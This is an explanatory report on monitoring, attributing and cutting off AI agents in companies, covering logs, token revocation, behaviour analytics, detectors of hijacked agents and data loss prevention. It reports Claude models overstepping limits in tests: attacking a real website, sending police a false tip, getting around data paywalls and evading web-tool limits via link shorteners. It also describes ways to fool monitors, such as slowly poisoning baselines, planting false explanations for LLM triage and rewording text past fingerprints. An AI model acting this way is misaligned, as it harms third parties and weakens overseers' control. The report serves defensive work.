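A company can combine human approval with automated checking by treating the approved plan as a limit. The plan would state which files, accounts and recipients the agent may use, and an automated checker would compare every action with it. That would give the checker the rules that were missing in the tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. When the researchers reran 384 tasks with those rules stated at the start, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them. However, the researchers took the rules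 from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete, while a busy manager writing a plan will leave things out.

The agent therefore also has to ask the person again when it needs something the plan doesn't cover. Developers seem to want this. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or production code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. The invoice agent would have to ask about a supplier's new bank account even if the clerk had approved the whole March payment run that morning.

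## Activity logs, attribution and cutting off access

When a harmful action gets past permissions, logins and approvals, the company has to find out what happened and who caused it. It relies on activity logs, which most business systems write automatically. A typical entry records the time, the account, the device and network address the request came from, the action, what it affected and whether it succeeded. For example, the supplier database's log might show that a supplier's bank details were replaced at 14:03 from an accounts clerk's login, on the clerk's laptop.

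### From a log entry to a person

The log entry names an account, and an investigator has to work out who was using it. The identity provider shows which employee owns the account, when they logged in and how they proved their identity. The network address may place the laptop in the office. Monitoring software on the laptop can show which program sent the request and whether the screen was unlocked. The clerk's manager confirms that the clerk was at work that day, and the investigator asks the clerk why the bank details changed.

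None of this proves that the clerk did it, because a colleague could have used the unlocked laptop. But companies forbid employees to share accounts, and most employees comply, so the account's owner is nearly always the right person to question.

If a clerk lets an agent use a logged-in session, the log entry can look exactly as it would if the clerk had acted, with the same laptop and IP address. If the agent works in a vendor's cloud browser instead, the entry shows the vendor's IP address, and an investigator may mistake the agent for an intruder using a stolen session.

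The company cannot fairly discipline the clerk based on such an entry. The clerk may have been in a meeting at 14:03 while the agent followed an instruction hidden in an invoice. But proof that the agent made the change doesn't clear the clerk either, because the clerk may have told it to. An employee who wants to divert a payment could even use an agent to do it and blame the agent afterwards. The clerk may also have broken a rule against lending sessions to agents, but that is a different offence from changing a supplier's bank details and requires different evidence.

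### The fields that restore the chain

OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect about an agent's actions. Applied to the changed bank details, the list looks roughly like this.

| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | The accounts clerk | Identity provider |
| Agent | The invoice agent, copy 37 of 50 | Identity provider, which issued that copy's credentials |
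| Task | Process the March invoices | The service that issued the task's token, or the agent's own software |
| Tool and destination | "Update supplier", in the supplier database | Tool gateway |
| Approval | None, because a rule allowed the change | Tool gateway or approval service |
| Result | New account number saved | Supplier database |

The tool gateway sits between agents and the systems they use. It receives each tool call, allows or blocks it, and records the decision. A delegated token helps by naming both the clerk and the agent. Monitoring on the endpoint (the laptop or server where the agent runs) records the state of that machine, such as whether someone had altered the agent's software. The harness (the agent's own software) can show which document the model had just read and the reason it gave for the call.

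Investigators also need to know which permission allowed the action. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), treats this as separate information that an agent's identity cannot replace. If the invoice agent had explicit permission to change bank details, an administrator probably made a mistake. If it had no such permission but the change still went through, the supplier database failed to enforce its limits.

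The fields come from several systems, so each system should record the same task number, which the agent's software sends with every call. Investigators can often match a person's actions by time, because one person does one thing at a time. But fifty copies of an agent that each make five calls a second produce 250 entries in that second, which are hard to match by time alone.

If the harness stores everything the agent reads, its log may contain copies of sensitive documents such as contracts and salary lists. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions, and as little content as possible. Leaving out content makes prompt injection harder to investigate, because the attacker's text is the main evidence and the attacker may delete the original. A company could keep copies of the documents that led to high-impact actions in a locked archive for a few months.

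With these additions, logging works for agents much as it does for employees, but the account name no longer reliably shows who acted.

### What an agent's own record is worth

Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into the agent's software from logging at a boundary, such as a gateway, that the agent's calls have to cross. Built-in logging captures plans and explanations that never reach the gateway. But it runs on the same machine as the agent, so an intruder, or an agent that can run commands there, may be able to change or delete the log. A gateway on a separate machine avoids this problem, though it records only the calls that pass through it.

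The harness also records both the model's tool calls and its explanations for them, and the records of the calls deserve more trust. When the model calls the payment tool, ordinary software logs the call and the amount. The stored explanation for the payment is text that the model wrote. It may help an investigator find the invoice that misled the agent, but it cannot establish that the payment was legitimate.

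An agent's explanation of its actions can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of them attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. A model that believed it was in a simulation could still describe its target as part of an exercise, while a network log would show a real company's address.

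In February 2026 Booth and colleagues were still asking industry how agents could log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. For actions, much of the answer is familiar, which is to send each entry immediately to a separate system where the agent can add records but not edit them. Intent is harder because a digital signature can prove that nobody has changed an explanation since the agent's software stored it, but not that the explanation was true. Booth and colleagues also asked how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that the person cannot later deny giving it. An approval signed with that person's passkey would come close if it covered the exact action.

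### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Even a complete log is of little use until someone reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved.

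One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote in its tip, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

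According to ABC News, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything destructive. Anthropic had not barred it from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. ABC News reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it informed the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police say the company had already shut down the test process on 28 September.

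The police had the tip in their records all along, but the name and contact fields were blank, and they learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them. Anthropic's records were detailed enough to reconstruct the task, the instructions and the text of the message, and to show that the instructions had a gap. But those records were no use to the police until someone at Anthropic looked at them.

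Another test in the same report shows why the destination's record matters. Novaknown reports that Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. An agent making that mistake might log the form as unsent, and only the website's log would show that it was submitted.

The break-ins during the cybersecurity tests also went unnoticed for months. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. According to The Next Web, it searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases. The victims' own monitoring did not reliably catch the break-ins either. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed them.

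An AI developer ran these tests. A company with a dozen agents has far less to read, but it also has fewer people to read it and may not keep transcripts at all. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Once someone notices a problem, the company has to cut the agent off. When a company dismisses an employee, it takes back the laptop and disables the account, and a gap of an hour between the two rarely matters. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because one can happen without the other.

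If an administrator shuts down the invoice agent, a subagent on another server may keep working with a token the agent has already passed to it. If the administrator instead revokes the token and leaves the agent running, the agent may continue with a different token or finish work for which it already has the data.

| What the administrator does | What may continue |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent's process | Subagents, and anyone else who holds its tokens |
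| Blocks new credentials | Tokens already issued, until they expire |
| Revokes issued tokens | Work in progress, and services that haven't learned of the revocation |
| Cancels queued work | Payments the bank has already carried out |

Many services save time by checking a token's signature and expiry date themselves instead of querying the server that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. To prevent this, the issuing server has to notify each service of the revocation, or the service has to query the server before every risky action.

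The company should also be able to stop one agent without stopping everything else. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected so that useful work can continue. This requires the agent to have its own identity, as attribution does. If the agent is using the clerk's session, the administrator has to log the clerk out too, and may hesitate to do that at the end of the month.

### Eighteen thousand calls in an hour

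A thief who stole an access token valid for 60 minutes and used it five times a second could make 18,000 calls before it expired. An employee who clicks once every ten seconds would take 360 actions in the same time.

Many response procedures suit the employee's pace. An alert waits in a queue until an analyst opens it, checks the account and phones the owner. If that takes 15 minutes, a dishonest employee can perform another 90 actions in that time and the thief can make another 4,500 calls. Cutting the token's lifetime to five minutes would limit the thief to 1,500 calls, and adding a limit of one call a second would reduce that to 300.

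The rate of five calls a second is an assumption. An agent that waits for a language model before each step may be slower, while a thief with a simple script could be faster if the service allowed it. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Opening 4,500 invoices may do less harm than a single call that exports the customer database.

At this speed, the first response has to be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for its test environments that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

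False alarms limit how much of the response a company should automate. Stopping a payment run by mistake can leave suppliers unpaid, and an attacker might trigger alarms on purpose. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that the company has approved in advance, and having people decide serious or ambiguous cases. A company could reasonably approve pausing one copy of an agent and refusing it new credentials for 15 minutes, because an analyst can easily undo both.

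### How many companies could do this

Deloitte's 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise*, as cited by Wang and colleagues, found that 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and Wang and colleagues give neither the sample size nor a definition of "mature". The 21% figure also covers governance in general, so it could include companies that have never tried to trace an agent's action or shut an agent down.

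A company can measure its ability to trace what an agent did and to stop it. OpenAI recommends response drills before agents get broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The security team could also pick a random payment from last week's log and time how long it takes to identify the person, agent and task behind it. To test whether it can cut off access, the team could shut down a test agent, revoke its tokens and keep trying them on every connected service until all of them reject the tokens.

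## Behaviour analytics

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) picks out the few entries in a company's activity logs that a person should review, since nobody can read them all. It compares activity with a baseline, the record of what is normal for an account or device. The calculations work for any stream of events, but much of what goes wrong with agents comes from comparing them with the wrong baseline.

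### From log entries to an alert

Commercial products differ in detail. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested several designs and published their formulas. One of them works like this:

1. The software collects events from many logs and works out which account, device or program each event belongs to.
2. During a warm-up period it learns a baseline for each of them, such as the applications a person uses or the amount of data a program reads.
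3. It compares new events with the baseline. It produces a signal for anything new, such as an account's first visit to a database, and for unusual volumes.
4. It adds each signal to a running risk score for the account.
5. It raises an alert when the score reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, provided that two signals agree or one is strong.

The software measures unusual volume with a z-score, *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *x* is today's count, *μ* is the baseline average and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually differs from the average. If daily counts followed a bell curve, a score above 3 would occur by chance on about one day in 740.

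One signal is weak evidence, because people do try new applications and have busy days. The software therefore combines signals with a formula called noisy-OR:

*r* ← 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

The current risk is *r* and the weight of the new signal is *w*. Suppose an account with a risk of 0 visits an unfamiliar database. This signal has a weight of 0.5, so the risk rises to 0.5. If the account immediately sends data to an unfamiliar destination, a signal with the same weight, the risk rises to 0.75 and an analyst gets an alert. Risk halves every six hours in Canale's design, so the same two signals six hours apart would raise it to only 0.625.

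The weight also depends on how often a rule fires. Canale's best version uses *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the signal's score and *f* is how many times its rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. This keeps common anomalies from overwhelming analysts.

### An employee and an agent on one account

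Suppose an employee opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and then lets an agent use the same account. The agent opens 4,000 files on its first day, which gives a z-score of (4,000 − 40) / 10 = 396. The software raises an alert, an analyst finds out about the agent and closes the alert, and the software continues learning.

Once the agent has been active on half the days in the baseline, the average is 2,020 files and the standard deviation is about 1,980, because every day is far from the average. If a thief uses the account to open 5,000 files in a day, the z-score is only 1.5. If the thief opens 400 files, ten times the employee's usual number, the z-score is −0.8, which is below average.

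Separate baselines would solve this. The table assumes that the agent's own daily count has a standard deviation of 200.

| Files opened in a day | Score with a separate baseline | Score with the mixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 400, through the employee's login | 36 | −0.8 |
| 5,000, through the agent | 5 | 1.5 |

The software needs log entries that show whether the employee or the agent acted, so that it can keep their baselines separate. It can't reliably infer this from behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script, makes the same pattern of network connections and differs only in the remote service it contacts. Rules that look only at behaviour either flag both or miss both. The paper's detector flags only the agent because it checks whether the remote address belongs to a language-model provider.

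An attacker can also contaminate a baseline on purpose. If a hijacked agent reads 5% more files each week, no single week looks strange, but after 20 weeks it is reading more than two and a half times as many files. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in October, proposes keeping a 24-hour baseline and a 90-day baseline and raising an alert when they diverge. It also proposes comparing the agent with others in the same role, which is less useful if the attacker has misled all of them with the same document.

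### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Even with clean baselines, most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them malicious. If a detector catches 90% of the malicious actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others, it produces nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, a day's alerts take analysts about 84 hours to check.

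This problem is older than agents, and Canale cites a paper on it from 2000. Agents make it worse because they add harmless actions much faster than they add attacks. Sharif estimates that an agent generates events at ten to a thousand times the rate of a human user. For false alarms not to outnumber real ones in the example, the detector could flag only about one in 110,000 harmless actions.

Judging whole tasks instead of single actions leaves fewer chances for false alarms. If the million actions belonged to 10,000 tasks, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms a day. But published detectors that judge whole agent runs have false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%.

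*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how misleading the usual test scores can be. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal case about 88% of the time. When only 2% of the test cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That figure ranged from about 7.5 to 25, depending on the share of normal cases that resembled attacks. A company that looks only at the AUROC could badly underestimate how many analysts it needs.

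### Four objections to baselines for agents

Building a baseline usually takes about 14 days, according to *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a 2026 white paper from Exabeam, which sells UEBA. Until then, rules that depend on the baseline don't trigger. Exabeam acknowledges that an agent that runs for only hours or days may never reach that point.

This objection is serious for a baseline built for each running copy of an agent, but not for a baseline built for the agent's role. If fifty copies of the invoice agent each run for an hour a day, together they produce 700 hours of activity in two weeks. Sharif's peer groups use this idea. An authority the company trusts signs the list of members, so a malicious agent cannot simply join a group whose baseline allows more. An agent built for a single unusual job still has no peers and no history, so only fixed rules can cover it.

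Another objection is that agents are too variable. Exabeam writes that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions. In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue that agents are "more predictable in some respects" than people because they follow programmed objectives and constraints, and that their patterns are easier to define precisely. But they don't measure how regular agents are, and they warn that agents can evade monitoring in more sophisticated ways.

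Both views can be right about different agents. The invoice agent may well behave more regularly than the clerk, because it does the same job all day, while the clerk goes on holiday, covers for colleagues and sometimes has to find a lost contract. A general assistant that takes requests from everyone in the company has no such routine. Even a narrow agent's behaviour can change overnight when its developer updates the model. Sharif would therefore require a signed record of every update, so that the monitoring software can tell an announced change from an unexplained one.

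Broad legitimate access causes a different problem. A clerk's first visit to the legal department's folder is a useful signal because clerks rarely go there. An agent that searches every folder it can access may open new ones all day, which would make first visits a weaker signal. Canale's simulation showed this effect with software that treated the first run of an unfamiliar program as suspicious. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the software's detection rate for attacks by new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

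Narrowing an agent's permissions can make unusual access a useful warning sign again, which better statistics can't do. An agent limited to the invoice folders has few new places to visit, so any attempt to leave them stands out. If an agent has wide access, the company needs a policy that defines what the agent may do. *Detecting Shadow AI* similarly argues that because an unapproved agent on an employee's computer does what its user asked, the question is whether the company has authorised the agent, which depends on identity and policy.

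Some harm is visible only across a sequence of actions, such as when an agent leaks a secret in several steps that each look harmless. Counting files or calls won't reliably detect this, because the agent's daily totals may be normal. The software has to analyse the order of the calls and the data passed between them.

### Learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from one agent's normal runs. It needs only a tool gateway's log of each call's inputs, output and place in the order. One of the test agents is a clinic assistant that reads a patient's symptoms, finds the right departments and fetches a checklist from each.

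The order of steps can vary without anything being wrong. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may get the orthopaedic checklist before or after the psychiatric one. TraceAegis therefore splits each run into shorter units that recur, such as reading the symptoms, analysing them and then contacting orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new run if a unit breaks the known order, or if it follows that order but its content makes no sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

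The researchers created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 1 is perfect. When the runs were not split into units, the best clinic score fell to 0.756.

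Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on a technology company's vulnerability-finding agent after the company's red team had tampered with the agent's workflow. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished testing the code. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such changes. This is good evidence that baselines can work for agents with a fixed workflow, but none of the three agents tested was a general assistant, so the results don't show whether baselines work for those.

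Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on both attacks and normal behaviour. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or a database. A detector given only the tool names, the response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the inputs had an AUROC of 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The best detector given the text of the inputs and responses reached 0.975.

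The attacks mostly changed the content of the agent's tool calls rather than which tools it called. The invoice agent likewise calls the payment tool whether the account number belongs to the supplier or a thief. A company that follows OpenAI's advice to store as little content as possible will therefore find these attacks harder to detect. It could run the detector at the gateway as the content passes through and store only the result, although Zavrak's version can judge a session only once it is complete.

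Zavrak also found that a common way of testing inflates detectors' scores. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the AUROC without content rose from 0.64 to 0.898 because the detector had memorised the tasks. Even with content and separate tasks, one detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed just the inputs. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned that model's style.

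Simpler rules that need no training take fewer resources but are less accurate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, but also 29.3% of normal runs.

The last column of this table applies each detector's error rates to a company where one run in 100 is an attack. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rows are not a ranking.

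| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96% | About 3% | 3 |
| Zavrak's detector with the highest AUROC on RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% | 8 |
| The same type of detector, on ATBench | 64% | 27% | 42 |
| Generic rules, on AgentDojo | 70% | 29% | 41 |

ATBench has 999 usable sessions with more than 2,000 different tools. Its attacks are harder to detect because they are subtle and most sessions are short. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, every figure in the last column would be about ten times higher.

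New tools can also make it harder to choose a detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that the ranking of detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the calls used tools from the training data. The detector that performs best in a company's trial may therefore not be the best one after developers connect several new tools. Larger datasets may help. *OpenClawBench* (2026) contains 26,503 recorded runs labelled as normal or abnormal, with the step at which each problem began, but human reviewers have given final labels to only 440 of them.

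### Canale's simulated company

Canale's study measures how many attacks a company would find with a realistic number of analysts. The simulation, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, has 200 people and 23 services that produce about 415,000 log entries a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, and counted how many attacks each detection design found before it exceeded ten false alarms a day.

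| Design | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|
| Fixed signatures of known attacks | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines alone | 7% |
| Signals combined, with less weight for common ones | 49% |
| The same, with rules tuned to the company | 63% |
| The same, with risk also passed between linked accounts and devices | 71% |

Baselines alone found 56% of the attacks if analysts accepted 317 false alarms a day, so most of the improvement in the table comes from ranking alerts better.

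Linking means that a signal about one account or device also adds 40% of its weight to the others connected with it. It raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks within one layer. Linking should suit agents, which often work in several systems under different credentials, but the software has to know which credentials belong together. When Canale removed the list of which employee owned which device, one of the designs produced 64% more false alarms.

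Companies may want a language model to read the alerts before analysts do. In Canale's tests, models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but for 31% to 44% of the attacks the software had found, they also discarded every alert. Attackers could make this worse by writing a false explanation into a field they controlled, such as a note that the operations team had authorised the program. A safer design sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was very high. This design found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. In three new simulated periods, it found 57%.

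The simulation doesn't assess AI agents separately. Its "non-human identities" are services, scheduled jobs and machines, which run conventional code. Its logs are ideal, and it includes about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company would expect. Both conditions favour the detectors.

Canale's weaker results may be a better guide for agents. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of the types held back from tuning. Many attacks on agents will be new to the people who write the rules. In another test, one design's detection rate with at most ten false alarms fell from 62% to 32% when the number of people and the amount of traffic both increased tenfold.

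The designs did even worse on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a red team. The baselines flagged about 32,000 new user-machine combinations a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, only one design detected any attacks, and it raised a single alert that covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The records came from one type of log and had no list of who owned what. An agent whose actions appear only in scattered login records would be similarly hard to monitor.

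### What vendors offer

Exabeam divides agents into three tiers, which roughly follow how they get access.

| Tier | Examples | What Exabeam monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots outside the company's systems | ChatGPT, Gemini | The employee's use of the chatbot, such as a sudden rise in requests |
| 2. Agents that work in company systems with several credentials | Claude Code, custom agents | Tasks, tool calls and credentials, as far as it can connect them |
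| 3. "Digital workers" with their own identity | OpenClaw, Devin | Everything it monitors for an employee, plus rules specific to AI |

Exabeam says its existing UEBA works "without modification" for tier 3. In its example, a malicious insider reconfigures a support-ticket agent to send customer data outside the company. The agent starts reading sensitive fields it has never used and transferring data in bulk, both of which depart from its baseline.

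Tier 2 is harder because one agent may appear as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository and as "svc-agent-bot" in a database, and the software treats them as unrelated accounts. Exabeam describes linking these accounts as a subject of active research. In July 2026 it was still developing software to label a custom agent's actions with the agent's identity. Until that software exists, an agent that misbehaves a little in each of five systems may not look suspicious in any of them.

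Exabeam recommends registering agents as formal users where possible, while Microsoft advises against giving them ordinary employee accounts. A company can follow both recommendations by giving each agent its own account and marking it as an agent in the directory. The UEBA software can then track each agent under one consistent name.

The product's AI-specific rules flag events such as a user's first successful use of an agent's tool, an unusual number of requests or an attempted prompt injection. Exabeam says these signals are weak individually but useful in combination. Its white paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for any of them, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how many alerts the product would produce.

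A company can test the product by planting a few dozen harmful sequences in a month of its own agents' logs, running the product on those logs, and counting both the sequences caught and the false alarms. Some of the planted attacks should be of types the vendor hasn't seen, because Canale's results suggest that familiar types will make the product look better than it is.

### A baseline for each role and task

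UEBA's statistical methods still work for agents if each baseline describes one role doing one kind of task. Canale found the same for conventional programs. At first, every design that kept false alarms manageable missed thefts of large amounts of data from a single system. Canale then gave each account a separate baseline for each database table and hour of the day, and a similar one for data copied between sites. The system then caught 29 of the 39 thefts with no additional false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 cases in which an attacker copied unusual amounts of data between sites. Canale designed these baselines after seeing which attacks had been missed, so they may work less well against others.

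For the invoice agent, files opened per invoice would be a better measure than files opened per day. If it normally opens three files per invoice, a busy month-end shouldn't trigger an alert, but opening 40 files for one invoice should. Sharif's measures include the number of different tools an agent uses, the cost of each task and how concentrated its payments are among recipients. A company could track these measures by role and task, and start a new baseline when the agent's job changes.

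Signals that rely on human limits should not be used on agents' accounts. Working at three in the morning or opening a file every second is suspicious for a clerk, but it may be what the company bought the agent to do. These signals are still useful on the clerk's account, as long as no agent shares it.

A good baseline still cannot show whether normal behaviour is acceptable. Sharif acknowledges that the method cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". If someone sets up the invoice agent to send every supplier list to an outside address from its first day, the software will treat this as normal. To stop it, the company needs a rule about where that data may go.

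## Data loss prevention

A data loss prevention (DLP) tool has three main ways of recognising sensitive data.

The simplest way to detect sensitive data is to search for patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, so the tool looks for strings of that length and applies a checksum to rule out order numbers. The checksum doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. About one random number in ten does too, so the tool may also look for a word like "expiry" nearby. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026) says that most detection in company products still relies on patterns or keywords. *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis* (Weaver, Shen and Johnson) points out that patterns often miss intellectual property, which has no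 fixed format.

Fingerprinting protects known documents by detecting copies of their text. The tool might split a document into overlapping sequences of eight words, which gives 1,193 sequences for a 1,200-word document, and store a hash of each one. It does the same with outgoing text and raises an alert if enough hashes match, so it can recognise a copied page even if someone renames the file or pastes the text into an email.

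A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or message. The tool only has to read the tag, not the content. Palo Alto Networks, which sells DLP, also advises buyers to look for machine-learning classifiers and text recognition for images.

DLP tools check data at the points where it usually leaves the organization. They scan email, inspect uploads to websites, monitor USB drives and printers on employees' computers, and check who can open files in cloud storage. AIMultiple, an industry site, tested several products and found that they covered email, devices and applications well but had persistent trouble classifying data.

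DLP relies on data leaving as a recognisable copy, by a route the tool monitors. When the tool warns the sender instead of blocking the transfer, it also relies on the sender reconsidering. These assumptions are reasonable for employees, who usually find it easier to attach a file than to rewrite it.

### A merger memo in two sentences

Suppose a finance director writes a three-page memo about buying Larkfield, a competitor, and labels it Confidential. The DLP tool has the memo's fingerprint. An analyst with permission to read the memo asks an agent which large payments to expect this spring. The agent finds the memo and answers, "The company intends to acquire Larkfield in May for about €340 million. It will borrow half of the price." The analyst pastes this answer into an email to an outside consultant.

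| What the tool checks | The memo as an attachment | The agent's answer in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | No card or account numbers | No card or account numbers |
| Fingerprint | All 1,193 sequences match | None of the 12 sequences matches |
| Label | Confidential | None |
| File | A document | None |

The tool would block the attachment but let the email through, although the email contains the most valuable facts in the memo.

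Employees could always summarise a confidential memo by hand, and DLP never stopped them from describing one over the phone. But an employee who has read the memo has usually seen its label, while an analyst who gets the contents from an agent may never have opened it, and the agent's answer may not name its source. Summarising documents is also one of the main things companies use agents for, so this kind of leak can happen when nobody is trying to evade DLP.

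A keyword rule for "Larkfield" would catch this answer but miss one that said "a competitor" instead. The rule would also block harmless emails if Larkfield were a customer as well as a competitor.

Fingerprints can survive light editing. Changing one word breaks at most eight of the eight-word sequences, but changing every eighth word breaks them all. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) measured a related risk, that someone could find the original of an anonymised document by searching for its phrases. After a small language model rewrote whole documents, about 50% to 70% of the phrases still led back to the originals. When the model had a full list of phrases to change, at most 0.3% still did, but with a shorter list the figure was up to 43%. A fingerprint might therefore catch an agent's ordinary rewrite but miss one that thoroughly disguises the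 text. The study did not test DLP products or short summaries, which keep much less of the original wording.

Companies can also hide marks in a document's text, such as invisible characters, to trace copies. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) found that rewording the text defeated every type of hidden mark it tested.

### Recognising meaning instead of wording

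Conventional detection also struggles with encoded or rearranged data. In *DataSIR*, Mo, Liu and colleagues altered about 132,000 samples of sensitive data in 21 ways, such as reversing the text or converting it to Morse code. Conventional language-processing tools had recognition accuracy below 5%, while large language models scored above 60%. These changes differ from paraphrasing, so a company can't use the scores to estimate how many summaries its product would miss. But an agent that can run code can apply most of these changes in one step.

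A language model could also recognise a planned acquisition from the two sentences about Larkfield. It would still need to be told whether the plan was secret, because the same sentences would be harmless the day after the company announced the deal. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is designed to check what programmers send to coding agents, including text in Korean, Japanese and Chinese. It gives the model the company's rules as an ordinary written document, which worked considerably better than the same rules in a structured format.

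A DLP tool can itself disclose sensitive data. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that cloud-based DLP products require companies to upload sensitive documents to a third party for classification, and proposes a model that runs on the company's own computers instead.

### Routes that DLP tools don't watch

An agent in a vendor's cloud may read customer records from one online service and write a report in another. The data passes between the providers without touching the employee's laptop or the company's mail server, so tools there have nothing to inspect. Cyera's *AI Agents are breaking data security, here’s how to fix it* (2026) adds that an agent may hold data in its context and transform it before using it elsewhere. Cyera sells data security products for agents, but its description matches the merger example.

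Data can also leave the company before the agent writes anything. At each step, the harness sends the model the material needed for that step. If an outside provider runs the model and the agent reads a merger memo, the provider receives the memo too. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a separate disclosure, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to another company. Likewise, if a tool's developer changes it to forward data to an outside service, the company has a new disclosure to assess, even though the tool's name and inputs haven't changed.

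Some DLP tools inspect traffic to ChatGPT, which is how the security company Zscaler could count 410 million DLP violations involving it in one year, almost twice as many as the year before. That figure is the number of times DLP rules fired, and many of those alerts may have been false. Trade reporting sometimes exaggerates the gap in DLP coverage of AI tools. ITWeb Brainstorm cites Zscaler's count, but also writes that none of the controls designed for attachments, USB drives and cloud storage apply when an employee pastes a client list into a free AI account.

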